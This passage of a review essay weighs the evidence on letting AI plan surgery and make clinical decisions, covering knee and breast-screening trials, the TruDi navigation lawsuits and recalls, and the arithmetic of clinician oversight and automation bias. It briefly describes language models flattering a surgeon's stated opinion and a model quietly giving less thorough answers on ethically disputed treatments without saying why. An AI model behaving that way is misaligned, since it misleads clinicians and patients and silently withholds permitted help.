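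The RACER-Knee trial is a much better test of the link between precision and outcome. In the trial, 33 surgeons at ten British hospitals performed knee replacements on 339 patients, using either the Mako robotic arm or ordinary instruments. To keep patients from knowing which operation they had received, the researchers gave everyone the same CT scan and made small sham cuts in the conventional group where the robot's pins would have gone (Vaishya, 2026, *RACER-Knee Trial*).

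Surgery was more precise with the robot, leaving the leg's alignment an average of 2.0° away from the plan, compared with 2.8° without it. Patients reported similar results after a year on the main measure, the Forgotten Joint Score, which rates how little people notice their artificial joint. HealthDay's *Robotic arm assisted TKR offers similar outcome to conventional TKR* (2026) reports average scores of 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event. According to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*, the robotic operation also took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more. The researchers will follow the patients for ten years, so a difference in repeat surgery may still appear.

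To explain the result, Vaishya suggests that carrying out an imperfect plan more exactly will not help the patient if surgeons do not know the ideal alignment for a given knee. This applies equally to AI planning, and hip planning software that gives every cup the same target angles has the same problem.

RACER-Knee also shows how far weaker studies can mislead. *Forgotten joint score one year after robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty* (Guerreiro, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) looked back at 181 patients and found a typical score of 72.5 after robotic surgery and 61.8 after conventional surgery. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled six earlier studies and found a 5.6-point advantage for the robot at one year. That advantage lies outside RACER-Knee's 95% confidence interval, which ran from 7.5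 points in favour of conventional surgery to 4.5 points in favour of the robot. Most studies of AI hip planning have the same kind of design as those RACER-Knee contradicted, and they often report smaller benefits.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Surgical planning lacks the kind of large randomised trial that has tested AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national programme to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI-supported group, AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

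The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. An interval cancer may be one the readers missed, so this measure does not depend on whether the AI agreed with a radiologist on the day. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

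The trial shows that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, while correctly clearing the same share of healthy women. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, but notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Cancer detection is therefore still a surrogate measure, though a much better one than implant size.

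The trial delegated one narrow decision to the AI, whose score determined whether a second radiologist would read the scan. A human still read every scan. The trial also tested only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) found that a newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in Sweden. The update appears to be an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader.

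Studies of AI reading without a radiologist are also fairly encouraging. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared AI with the first human reader on about 116,000 screening cases. AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the human reader, but it would have recalled 65 women per 1,000 for more tests, compared with 55. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a screening programme weighs about two extra cancers found against ten extra recalls. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reviews a prospective Swedish trial in which AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as the standard reading, which met the trial's threshold for being no worse.

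### Language models and robots that act alone

Language models could in principle answer larger questions, such as whether to operate at all. Researchers have mostly tested them by giving them real patients' records and comparing their answers with specialists' answers. In *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with a hospital's cancer team more often on treatments that guidelines tie to the tumour's biology than on how to operate. *Assessing GPT-4o in cataract surgery decision-making* (2026) found a similar divide in an older model. Given data on 146 eyes, GPT-4o chose a suitable artificial lens in 38% of cases, compared with 72% for surgeons. Its choice was suitable in 90% of cases for simple lenses that focus at one distance, but in only 9% for the most complex type.

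Other studies have tested newer models in similar ways. Işık, Baklacı and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of Gemini and DeepSeek large language models*, scored two models' plans for 121 ear operations, using a scale that four specialists devised. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making*, had four models choose treatments for hospital patients with hip impingement, a condition in which the bones of the joint catch on each other. These studies measure how well the models' answers agree with experts' or how highly experts rate them. They do not measure what happens to patients who get the treatment a model chose, and a model that disagreed with the specialists for good reason would score lower.

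One result supports delegating to AI over taking its advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but doctors with access to it scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those without it. If that held for real patients, leaving the final diagnosis to doctors would make it less accurate. But the cases were already written up, and in the earlier study of the public, the models did far worse when people had to describe their own symptoms.

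There is even less evidence on robots that act alone. RACER-Knee did not test one, because the surgeon controls the Mako arm throughout, and even the TSolution One, which mills bone, needs a surgeon's approval first. The results from robotic knee surgery therefore show what happens when a surgeon has a steadier tool, but do not test letting the tool decide.

### Patients who lose when a hospital refuses

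Human care also causes a lot of harm. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. A hospital that rejects an AI system because it sometimes fails is choosing to keep the errors it already has. Those errors are easier to accept because they are familiar, even though they still harm patients.

But the 795,000 figure counts harm from human error, and it doesn't show how much of that harm AI would prevent. Because it covers only diagnosis, it also doesn't support using software to choose the size of a hip implant. The case for delegating each task requires evidence that specialists are making errors or patients are waiting, and that the system would reduce those errors or waits.

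Breast screening meets that demand. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) reports that several countries struggle to have two radiologists read each scan because they have too few experienced ones. In Sweden, AI cut radiologists' reading by almost half. Screening for diabetic eye disease is similar. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes that Sánchez reviews, an autonomous system detected 87% of those with the disease. It would miss about one case in eight, which is worse than a perfect specialist would do but better than no screening.

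The moral case for delegating is most pressing in emergency surgery. Coskun, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, use the example of a perforated stomach ulcer, where each hour before surgery raises the risk of death and a single surgeon on call often has to decide. They put 24 questions drawn from a guideline to five free chatbots. Good answers would show knowledge of the guideline but not the ability to judge a particular patient at night, and the patient would still need a surgeon to operate.

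That limit applies to hip replacement too, since faster planning does not add surgeons or operating theatres. Whether AI saves time also depends on how the hospital planned operations before. Altahtamouni and colleagues cite a study in which AI planned a hip replacement in under two minutes, while manual planning took three hours. But *The role of artificial intelligence in preoperative planning for Total Hip Arthroplasty* (2024) reports that AI planning takes longer than using templates on a flat X-ray. It also requires a CT scan. AI is clearly more accurate than templates, and clearly quicker than manual three-dimensional planning, which is about as accurate as AI. A hospital therefore gains either accuracy or speed, depending on which method AI replaces.

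Planning software may be easier to justify as a way to widen access to good surgery than as a way to widen access to surgery in general. The same 2024 review describes a study in which junior surgeons who used AI-HIP operated faster, with less blood loss, and fewer of their patients had implants loosen or bones break around the implant. Senior surgeons who used it were no faster, and their patients lost no less blood. If that finding holds up, patients who would not get a senior surgeon have the most to gain, but their surgeons are also the least able to spot a bad plan.

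Places that are short of specialists often lack evidence too. Sánchez searched for studies of AI-assisted diagnosis from Latin America and found none that met his criteria, although health systems there usually import such tools without testing them locally. A shortage of specialists lowers the standard that an AI system has to beat, but it is not evidence that the system beats that standard there.

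### Where the argument holds

The added risks are the least studied part of the case. Few of the hip studies reported costs or extra radiation. In the study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, none of the 55 patients in the AI group had a dislocation or other serious complication, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

| Decision | As accurate as specialists | Better results for patients | Benefit exceeds added risk | Relieves a shortage |
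|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which mammograms need a second reader | Yes, in one large trial | More cancers found; effect on deaths unknown | Probably | Yes |
| Size of a hip implant | Probably, on little direct evidence | Not shown beyond small, early gains | Unknown | Hardly |
| Whether and how to operate (language models) | Varies by task; weaker on surgical detail | Not shown | Unknown | Possibly, where no specialist is available |

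Breast screening programmes have good grounds to let AI decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The case for letting AI replace radiologists entirely is promising but weaker, because the large trial did not test this.

For hip implants, the evidence supports using AI to draft the plan, but not treating the draft as final. Even in the study where AI did best, one cup in eleven differed from the planned size, and in the study where it did worst, almost half did. The surgeon corrected these during the operation with little extra effort, since the surgeon has to be there anyway and can see whether the cup fits. Leaving the size entirely to AI would save a few minutes, but the surgeon could no longer make that correction.

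The decision to operate is different because a patient may face it with no specialist nearby. A language model might help most in that situation, but nobody has yet shown that patients who follow its advice do better than those who don't have it.

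## The case against delegating: failures, hidden errors and values

The lack of evidence that patients benefit is a reason to run trials, but critics of delegation also raise objections that a good average result in a trial would not remove. Systems that test well can fail in use, and they may fail most often on unusual patients. Some of their errors are also hard to see. Finally, a surgical plan involves choosing between risks, and that choice belongs to the patient however well the software calculates the risks.

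### The TruDi sinus-navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons operating through the nose where an instrument's tip is relative to structures such as the base of the skull and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. It does this by combining a scan of the patient's head with tracking of the instruments. In 2021, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

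The device had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, the agency has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from another patient's nose.

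Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. The same surgeon treated both women, using a balloon to widen the opening of a blocked sinus. He had consulted for Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 up to 2024. Fernihough alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and wanted AI partly as a marketing tool. Reuters could not verify the claims in either suit. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI to any injury.

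Before suing, Ralph asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions so that she could learn whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor who monitored her nerves during the operation, or the navigation system. A trial judge agreed, but an appeal court reversed the order in June 2024. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, held that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on it. Like the patient with the dislocated hip, she has an injury with several possible causes, and her case shows how hard it can be to establish which party is responsible.

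The suits have since moved slowly, largely because of arguments over documents. In February 2026, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*, from Mealey's, reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the two sides, apparently in Fernihough's case, to settle such a dispute themselves. On 21 September 2026, the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas refused Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of redacted passages, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That was probably in Ralph's case, since hers is the one before a Dallas state court. The ruling concerned access to evidence, not whether the company was at fault.

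Acclarent has also recalled parts of the system at least three times, and two of the recalls show that TruDi could mislead a surgeon even without AI. RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020) describes a recall of 14 suction instruments in March 2019, more than two years before AI was added, because the screen showed their tips pointing in the wrong direction. In November 2021, the company recalled another 1,543 suction instruments because of incorrect calibration, and RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery as a possible result.

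The third recall did involve software. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using TruDi with certain curettes (scraping instruments) until they had installed a new software version, because the screen could show the curette's tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a "software design change" and does not mention AI. Both lawsuits, however, are about balloon procedures, not curettes.

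### What the reports can and cannot show

A report to the FDA shows only that someone linked a device to an event. Reports often lack detail, and several may describe the same incident. Even a complete, accurate report may not identify the cause. If a report says the screen showed an instrument in the wrong place, the AI may have mislabelled the anatomy, the tracking may have slipped, or the staff may have set the system up badly. The surgeon may also have made the error while the screen was correct.

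The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate per operation, because nobody has published the number of operations. Reports rose from eight in about three years to 100 in about four, or from roughly 3 a year to 25 a year. The rate per operation rose ninefold if surgeons used TruDi equally often in both periods, but hardly changed if they used it nine times as often in the second. Reporting habits may have changed too, since surgeons who have read about a lawsuit are more likely to report the next problem. Many problems never reach the FDA.

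The wider figures have the same limits. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that appear on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. Only about 115 of the reports (8%) mention software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may have nothing to do with AI, since a listed device can also fail for other reasons, such as a faulty cable. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one abnormal event. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the difference shows how much the count of failures depends on who investigates.

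Recalls are better evidence of a fault, because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2025, found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices that took the FDA's most common route to market. The 43% is a share of recalls, and more than 96% of the devices got through their first year without one.

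Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and found that those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The estimated risk of recall was also about three times as high for devices that people had used incorrectly, but plausible values ranged from slightly below no difference to almost eleven times as high. Neither result shows that a clinical study would have prevented a recall, and a company that skips studies may also be careless in other ways.

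Supporters of delegation can reply that the expected-harm test already counts failures in use. Surgeons damaged arteries before navigation systems had AI, and if the AI prevents more injuries than it causes, withdrawing it would hurt patients. That reasoning is valid, but until someone measures how many injuries the AI causes and prevents, it could equally be used to defend a bad product. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals record the software version, what it displayed and how the team responded. A hospital that also counts its operations can calculate how often failures occur, which can't be determined from FDA reports alone, however many there are.

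TruDi's failures are relevant to whether AI should be allowed to decide, though supporters might object that it only advises. A surgeon who cannot see the artery has little else to go on. If the surgeon depends on the screen to know where the instrument is, they are in effect letting the system decide, even if it is labelled as advisory.

### Patients the software has rarely seen

Planning software learns mainly from ordinary anatomy, and it can fail in several ways when a patient has an old implant or a bone defect. Metal absorbs and scatters X-rays, which leaves false light and dark streaks on a CT scan, and the software may mark a streak as the edge of the bone. If disease has worn away the rim of the hip socket, a program trained on intact pelvises may still place a landmark where the rim would normally be, and every angle measured from that landmark will be wrong. Even if the software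 outlines the bone correctly, the bone may be too weak to hold the implant's cup.

The hip studies show some signs of this. In the severely dislocated hips, AI chose the exact cup size more often than templates did but also made more large errors. Some repeat operations planned with AI-HIP ended in dislocation even though the implant angles were acceptable, so a target that suits a first operation may not suit a second. Medically ordinary patients can also be unusual for the software. The evidence on AI hip planning comes mostly from China, so hospitals elsewhere cannot assume that their patients' bones or implants are similar enough.

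Published evidence seldom lets a hospital check how well a device works for particular groups of patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* looked at 43 recalled AI devices and found clinical performance studies for only 13. Of those 13, one had separate results for men and women, and two had results by age. Results for people with bone defects are much harder to collect because there are fewer such patients.

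One response is to send patients with unusual anatomy to a surgeon and let the software plan for the others. As a hypothetical example of how much this could help, suppose one patient in ten has unusual anatomy, and the software makes fewer serious errors than the surgeon on ordinary hips but four times as many on unusual ones.

| Who plans, for 10,000 patients (invented figures) | Serious errors, 9,000 ordinary hips | Serious errors, 1,000 unusual hips | Total |
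|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surgeon plans all | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Software plans all | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| Software plans ordinary hips, surgeon plans unusual ones | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| The same, but a fifth of unusual hips go to the software by mistake | 18 | 16 | 34 |

Software that plans every hip operation does better than the surgeon overall, but it raises the risk for patients with unusual anatomy from 1% to 4%. Sorting patients by anatomy first cuts the overall risk by about half, and even careless sorting achieves most of that reduction.

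It then matters who identifies the cases the software cannot handle. An old implant is easy to spot because it is in the patient's notes and bright white on the scan, but a bone defect may only become obvious once the surgeon has opened the joint. If the software has to identify these cases itself, it may miss them for the same reason it plans them badly.

Refusing to use software for unusual patients would be a mistake, though, because these patients can gain the most from a three-dimensional model. In Lu and colleagues' study, the warning that no stem would fit one woman's femur would have been useful even if the proposed sizes had been wrong.

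### Errors that look like good answers

A small error in a hip replacement plan is harder to notice than a large one, such as a cup placed outside the pelvis. If one landmark is a few millimetres out, the software still produces a tidy picture and an exact angle, so the surgeon has no particular reason to doubt the plan. Surgeons who seldom plan by hand may also lose the skill to notice such errors. Language models make the problem worse because they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

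*Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), by Omar, Sorin and colleagues, tested whether language models accept false details in medical cases. The researchers wrote 300 short cases and put one invented detail into each, such as a laboratory test or a disease that does not exist. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Telling GPT-4o, the best of the models, to be careful cut its rate from 53% to 23%. These models are now old, and newer ones may resist such errors better. But real cases can also contain false details, because the people who type them up make mistakes. A tired doctor may enter the wrong side of the body or misremember a previous operation.

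Giving a chatbot a mistaken opinion can do the same damage as giving it a mistaken fact. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A surgeon who writes "I think this patient needs a new hip, do you agree?" may get back a well-argued version of the same opinion. This looks like independent support, so the surgeon becomes more confident without having learned anything.

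A general model might also do worse work on some tasks without any sign of it in the answer. For example, a model trained to decline certain requests might give a less thorough answer about an ethically disputed treatment without explaining why. A hospital would have to test for this before using such a model to recommend treatments.

Human errors can be hidden too. A surgeon may be confidently wrong, or may go along with a senior colleague, and nobody can give the same surgeon the same patient twice to find out. With software, a hospital can submit the same case three times, with no opinion attached, with the correct opinion and with a wrong one, and count how often the wrong opinion changes the answer. It can also vary the wording of a task description to see whether that affects the quality of the work.

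Such tests find only the influences that somebody thought to vary. To find others, a hospital has to compare the system's decisions with their outcomes, which is easier for some decisions than for others. A second CT scan shows whether the cup is at the planned angle. But if a model recommends an operation and the patient recovers, nobody can tell whether that patient would have recovered without surgery. A system could therefore recommend too many operations for years, even if many of the patients were satisfied. This makes hidden errors a much stronger objection to delegating the decision to operate than to delegating the choice of implant size.

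### Whose risks the plan prefers

Even a system that had none of these faults and predicted every outcome correctly would need some way to decide which outcome is better. For cancer of the larynx, for example, removing the voice box may give patients a better chance of survival than radiotherapy, but they lose their natural speech. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and Survival*, put this choice to 37 healthy volunteers. About one in five would have chosen radiotherapy to keep their voice, despite the lower chance of survival.

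Suppose surgery that removes the patient's natural voice gives a 70% chance of surviving five years, and radiotherapy that preserves it gives 60% (both figures are invented). Let survival with a natural voice count as 1, death as 0, and survival without a natural voice as *v*, which depends on the patient. Surgery is then worth 0.7*v* and radiotherapy 0.6, so surgery is better only if *v* is above about 0.86. More data could make the survival estimates more precise, but it would not help determine *v*. A system that recommends whichever treatment has the higher survival rate in effect sets *v* to 1 for every patient.

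Hip surgery poses the same problem with lower stakes. Making the leg slightly longer can reduce the risk of dislocation by tightening the tissues around the new joint, but it leaves the patient with legs of unequal length. A dancer and a frail man who lives alone could reasonably want different plans even if their bones were identical. If software uses the same target for both, this trade-off is settled without their input.

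McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objects to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. She argues that if a system's value judgments are fixed and hidden, medicine could slide back towards paternalism, with a machine instead of a doctor deciding what is best for the patient. She wants systems that can take in each patient's values and help the patient and doctor discuss them, and does not conclude that AI should be kept out of such decisions.

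Such a system could estimate *v* by asking the patient how many years with a voice would be as good as ten years without one. A patient who answers eight has a *v* of 0.8. Surgery then scores 0.56, and the system should recommend radiotherapy. At a *v* of 0.9, surgery scores 0.63, and the system should recommend surgery.

But people's answers depend on how the question is worded. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, gave people the same figures for two lung cancer treatments, either as the chance of living or as the chance of dying. The share who preferred radiotherapy to surgery was 18% with the first wording and 44% with the second, and doctors were among those affected. If wording can change so many people's answers, a measured *v* of 0.8 may not be distinguishable from 0.9, and in the example that difference reverses the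 recommendation.

This counts against a system that turns a few answers into a final decision, but surgeons face the same difficulty and often have only a short appointment to deal with it. Software could ask the question both ways, point out where the answers conflict and give the patient a week to think about it. It could also show how close the result is, so that a patient near the threshold sees two reasonable options instead of one recommendation. Done well, this might respect patients' values better than much current practice.

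Asking patients about their preferences still would not entitle the system to choose for them. A patient may answer every question honestly and still feel sure that the recommendation is wrong, perhaps because no question covered her wish to read to her grandchild. Her refusal is better evidence of what she values than the system's score is. Asking about preferences therefore resolves the complaint that software imposes its designers' values, provided that the patient makes the final choice.

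That proviso is hard to meet during the operation, because the patient is under anaesthetic and cannot be asked. Surgeons often depart from the plan once they can see the bone, and some changes involve a trade-off, such as accepting a longer leg to get a stable joint. The surgeon has to ask the patient about the most likely trade-offs beforehand and use the answers during surgery. Software that adjusted its own plan during surgery would need those answers too.

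## Human oversight: whether a surgeon's review catches errors

The usual answer to these objections is to keep a surgeon in charge of the software. Oversight means review by a person who can detect a wrong output and has the power to change or stop it. Whether it protects patients depends on how many bad plans the reviewer corrects and how many good ones they make worse. In at least one recent experiment, doctors introduced more errors than they corrected.

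### Before, during or after

*Approval before action* means that a clinician accepts the output for each case before anything is done to the patient. For example, a surgeon may sign off a hip plan the day before the operation, when correcting an error takes a few minutes.

*Supervision with power to stop* means the system acts while a person watches. A surgeon can halt a robot that is milling bone, but may have only seconds to notice the problem and cannot put back bone already removed.

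*Checking afterwards by sample* means that a clinician reviews some cases once they are over, as in the later stages of Utah's acne pilot. The review comes too late for those patients, and a small sample can miss rare errors. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong and a doctor checks 100 at random, the doctor has a 35% chance of seeing none of the wrong ones.

### What a reviewer needs

A safety brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that keeping a human in the loop depends on the reviewer being effective and consistent, which is not always the case. A surgeon needs at least four things to review hip plans effectively and consistently.

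To catch errors in a plan, a surgeon needs time, because checking each landmark against the scan takes much longer than glancing at the finished picture. The surgeon also needs enough skill to make a reasonable plan without the software.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. A surgeon who sees only a bone model with the implant already in place can judge only whether the implant's position looks plausible. With the original CT slices, the surgeon can also check whether a landmark is actually on the bone. The software's explanation is a poor substitute for the scans because it comes from the same source as the possible error. The paper reports that such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation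 more.

Finally, the surgeon needs both the authority to refuse a plan and a practical alternative, such as time to plan by hand and other implant sizes in the operating theatre. Without these, a reviewer may have little effect on the plan but still take the blame when it fails.

### Ninety-five plans and no changes

The surgeon in Lu and colleagues' study accepted all 95 AI plans on screen but often chose a different implant during the operation. The study's percentages imply that 15 cups and 6 stems differed from the plan by more than one size.

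This is consistent with a careful review of good plans. The surgeon may have changed sizes because of weak bone or tight scar tissue, which a CT scan shows poorly or not at all. In that case, there would have been nothing to correct during the on-screen review. The results were also good, with a median difference in leg length of 1 millimetre and no repeat operations within two years.

But a surgeon who approved every plan without checking it would also have made no changes. A surgeon who knows that a wrong size can be corrected during the operation has little reason to spend long on the plan, and those later corrections would also have produced good results. Even a moderately useful review could have led to no changes. If 4% of the plans had contained a visible error and the surgeon had caught half of those errors, there would still have been about a 15% chance of no changes in 95 plans.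 The researchers would have needed to know which plans were wrong to judge the review.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer who changes many plans can add more errors than they remove. Suppose software makes 10,000 plans and 4% of them, or 400, are wrong. The reviewer corrects half of those, leaving 200, but also replaces 3% of the 9,600 good plans with bad ones, adding 288. The error rate rises from 4% to 4.9%. If the reviewer spoils only 1% of the good plans, the error rate falls to 3.0%.

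Let *e* be the share of plans that are wrong before review, *c* the share of wrong plans that the reviewer puts right, and *s* the share of good plans that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

Review reduces errors if this is less than *e*, which is true when

$$s < \frac{ec}{1-e}$$

In the example, the break-even point is 0.02/0.96, or about 2.1%. The condition can also be written as *c*/*s* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. The right side is 24 here, so the reviewer must be more than 24 times as likely to fix a wrong plan as to spoil a good one.

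It gets harder for a surgeon's review to improve the plans overall as the software gets better. If only 1% of plans are wrong, the share of wrong plans the surgeon catches has to be more than 99 times the share of good plans the surgeon spoils. A reviewer who catches half of the errors can therefore spoil no more than about 0.5% of the good plans. A surgeon whose review helped with one version of the software could make the next version's plans worse while working in the same way.

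The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which may undervalue surgeons' review. Review could be worthwhile at a much higher *s* if the errors surgeons catch would have led to repeat operations, while the ones they introduce are cups one size too large or too small that they notice during the operation. If the errors caught are ten times as severe as those introduced, the break-even point in the example rises from 2.1% to 21%.

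The same formula can be applied to real data. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. With CORA's advice, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

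The same physicians look worse as reviewers of CORA. The published counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians finished with the right answer in 34% of the decisions CORA got wrong, but with a wrong answer in 10.4% of those it got right. At that correction rate, review adds more errors than it removes once the second figure exceeds 4.8%. The physicians' final answers were wrong in 17.4% of decisions, compared with 12.5% if CORA's answers had been used without review.

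The exam questions came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data, and they included all the relevant facts. CORA would probably be less accurate with real patients, which would leave more errors for a reviewer to catch.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong, is the best-studied reason for missed errors. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

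Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice may be larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

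However, every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than none. Part of the gap may exist because one group had useful help with three more cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice did push accuracy below the baseline.

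Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate, so the effect in practice could be smaller, or it could be larger if months of correct suggestions made radiologists less watchful.

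Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it after wrong advice from CORA if they thought at least one of its citations supported that advice. They kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. Citations also helped physicians accept correct advice, so removing them would not clearly be an improvement. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own uncertainty may have affected both how they judged the citations and whether they changed their minds.

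Other studies are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which 9.1% of 5,264 AI-assisted readings changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and fewer changed for the worse. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no signs that specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how specialists respond to a dangerous error.

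Doctors can also give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a meeting report, describes a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one common measure of accuracy, yet seeing its output didn't improve their performance on average, because they underweighted it. Telling all reviewers to be more sceptical might therefore raise both *c* and *s*, and if the software is accurate, the extra spoiled plans could easily outnumber the extra errors caught.

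### AI alone or AI with a clinician

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the journal JAMA that human review will soon do more harm than good in some parts of medicine. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, covers mental tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. They contend that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects it will probably make the results worse.

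The American Medical Association disagreed. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Many patients would not, but their preference does not show that review makes care more accurate. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that two of Emanuel's co-authors have financial interests in medical AI. It also reports the essay's caveat that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases.

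The essay relies heavily on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, only some of them medical. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI alone outperformed the person alone, but when the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46.

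One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

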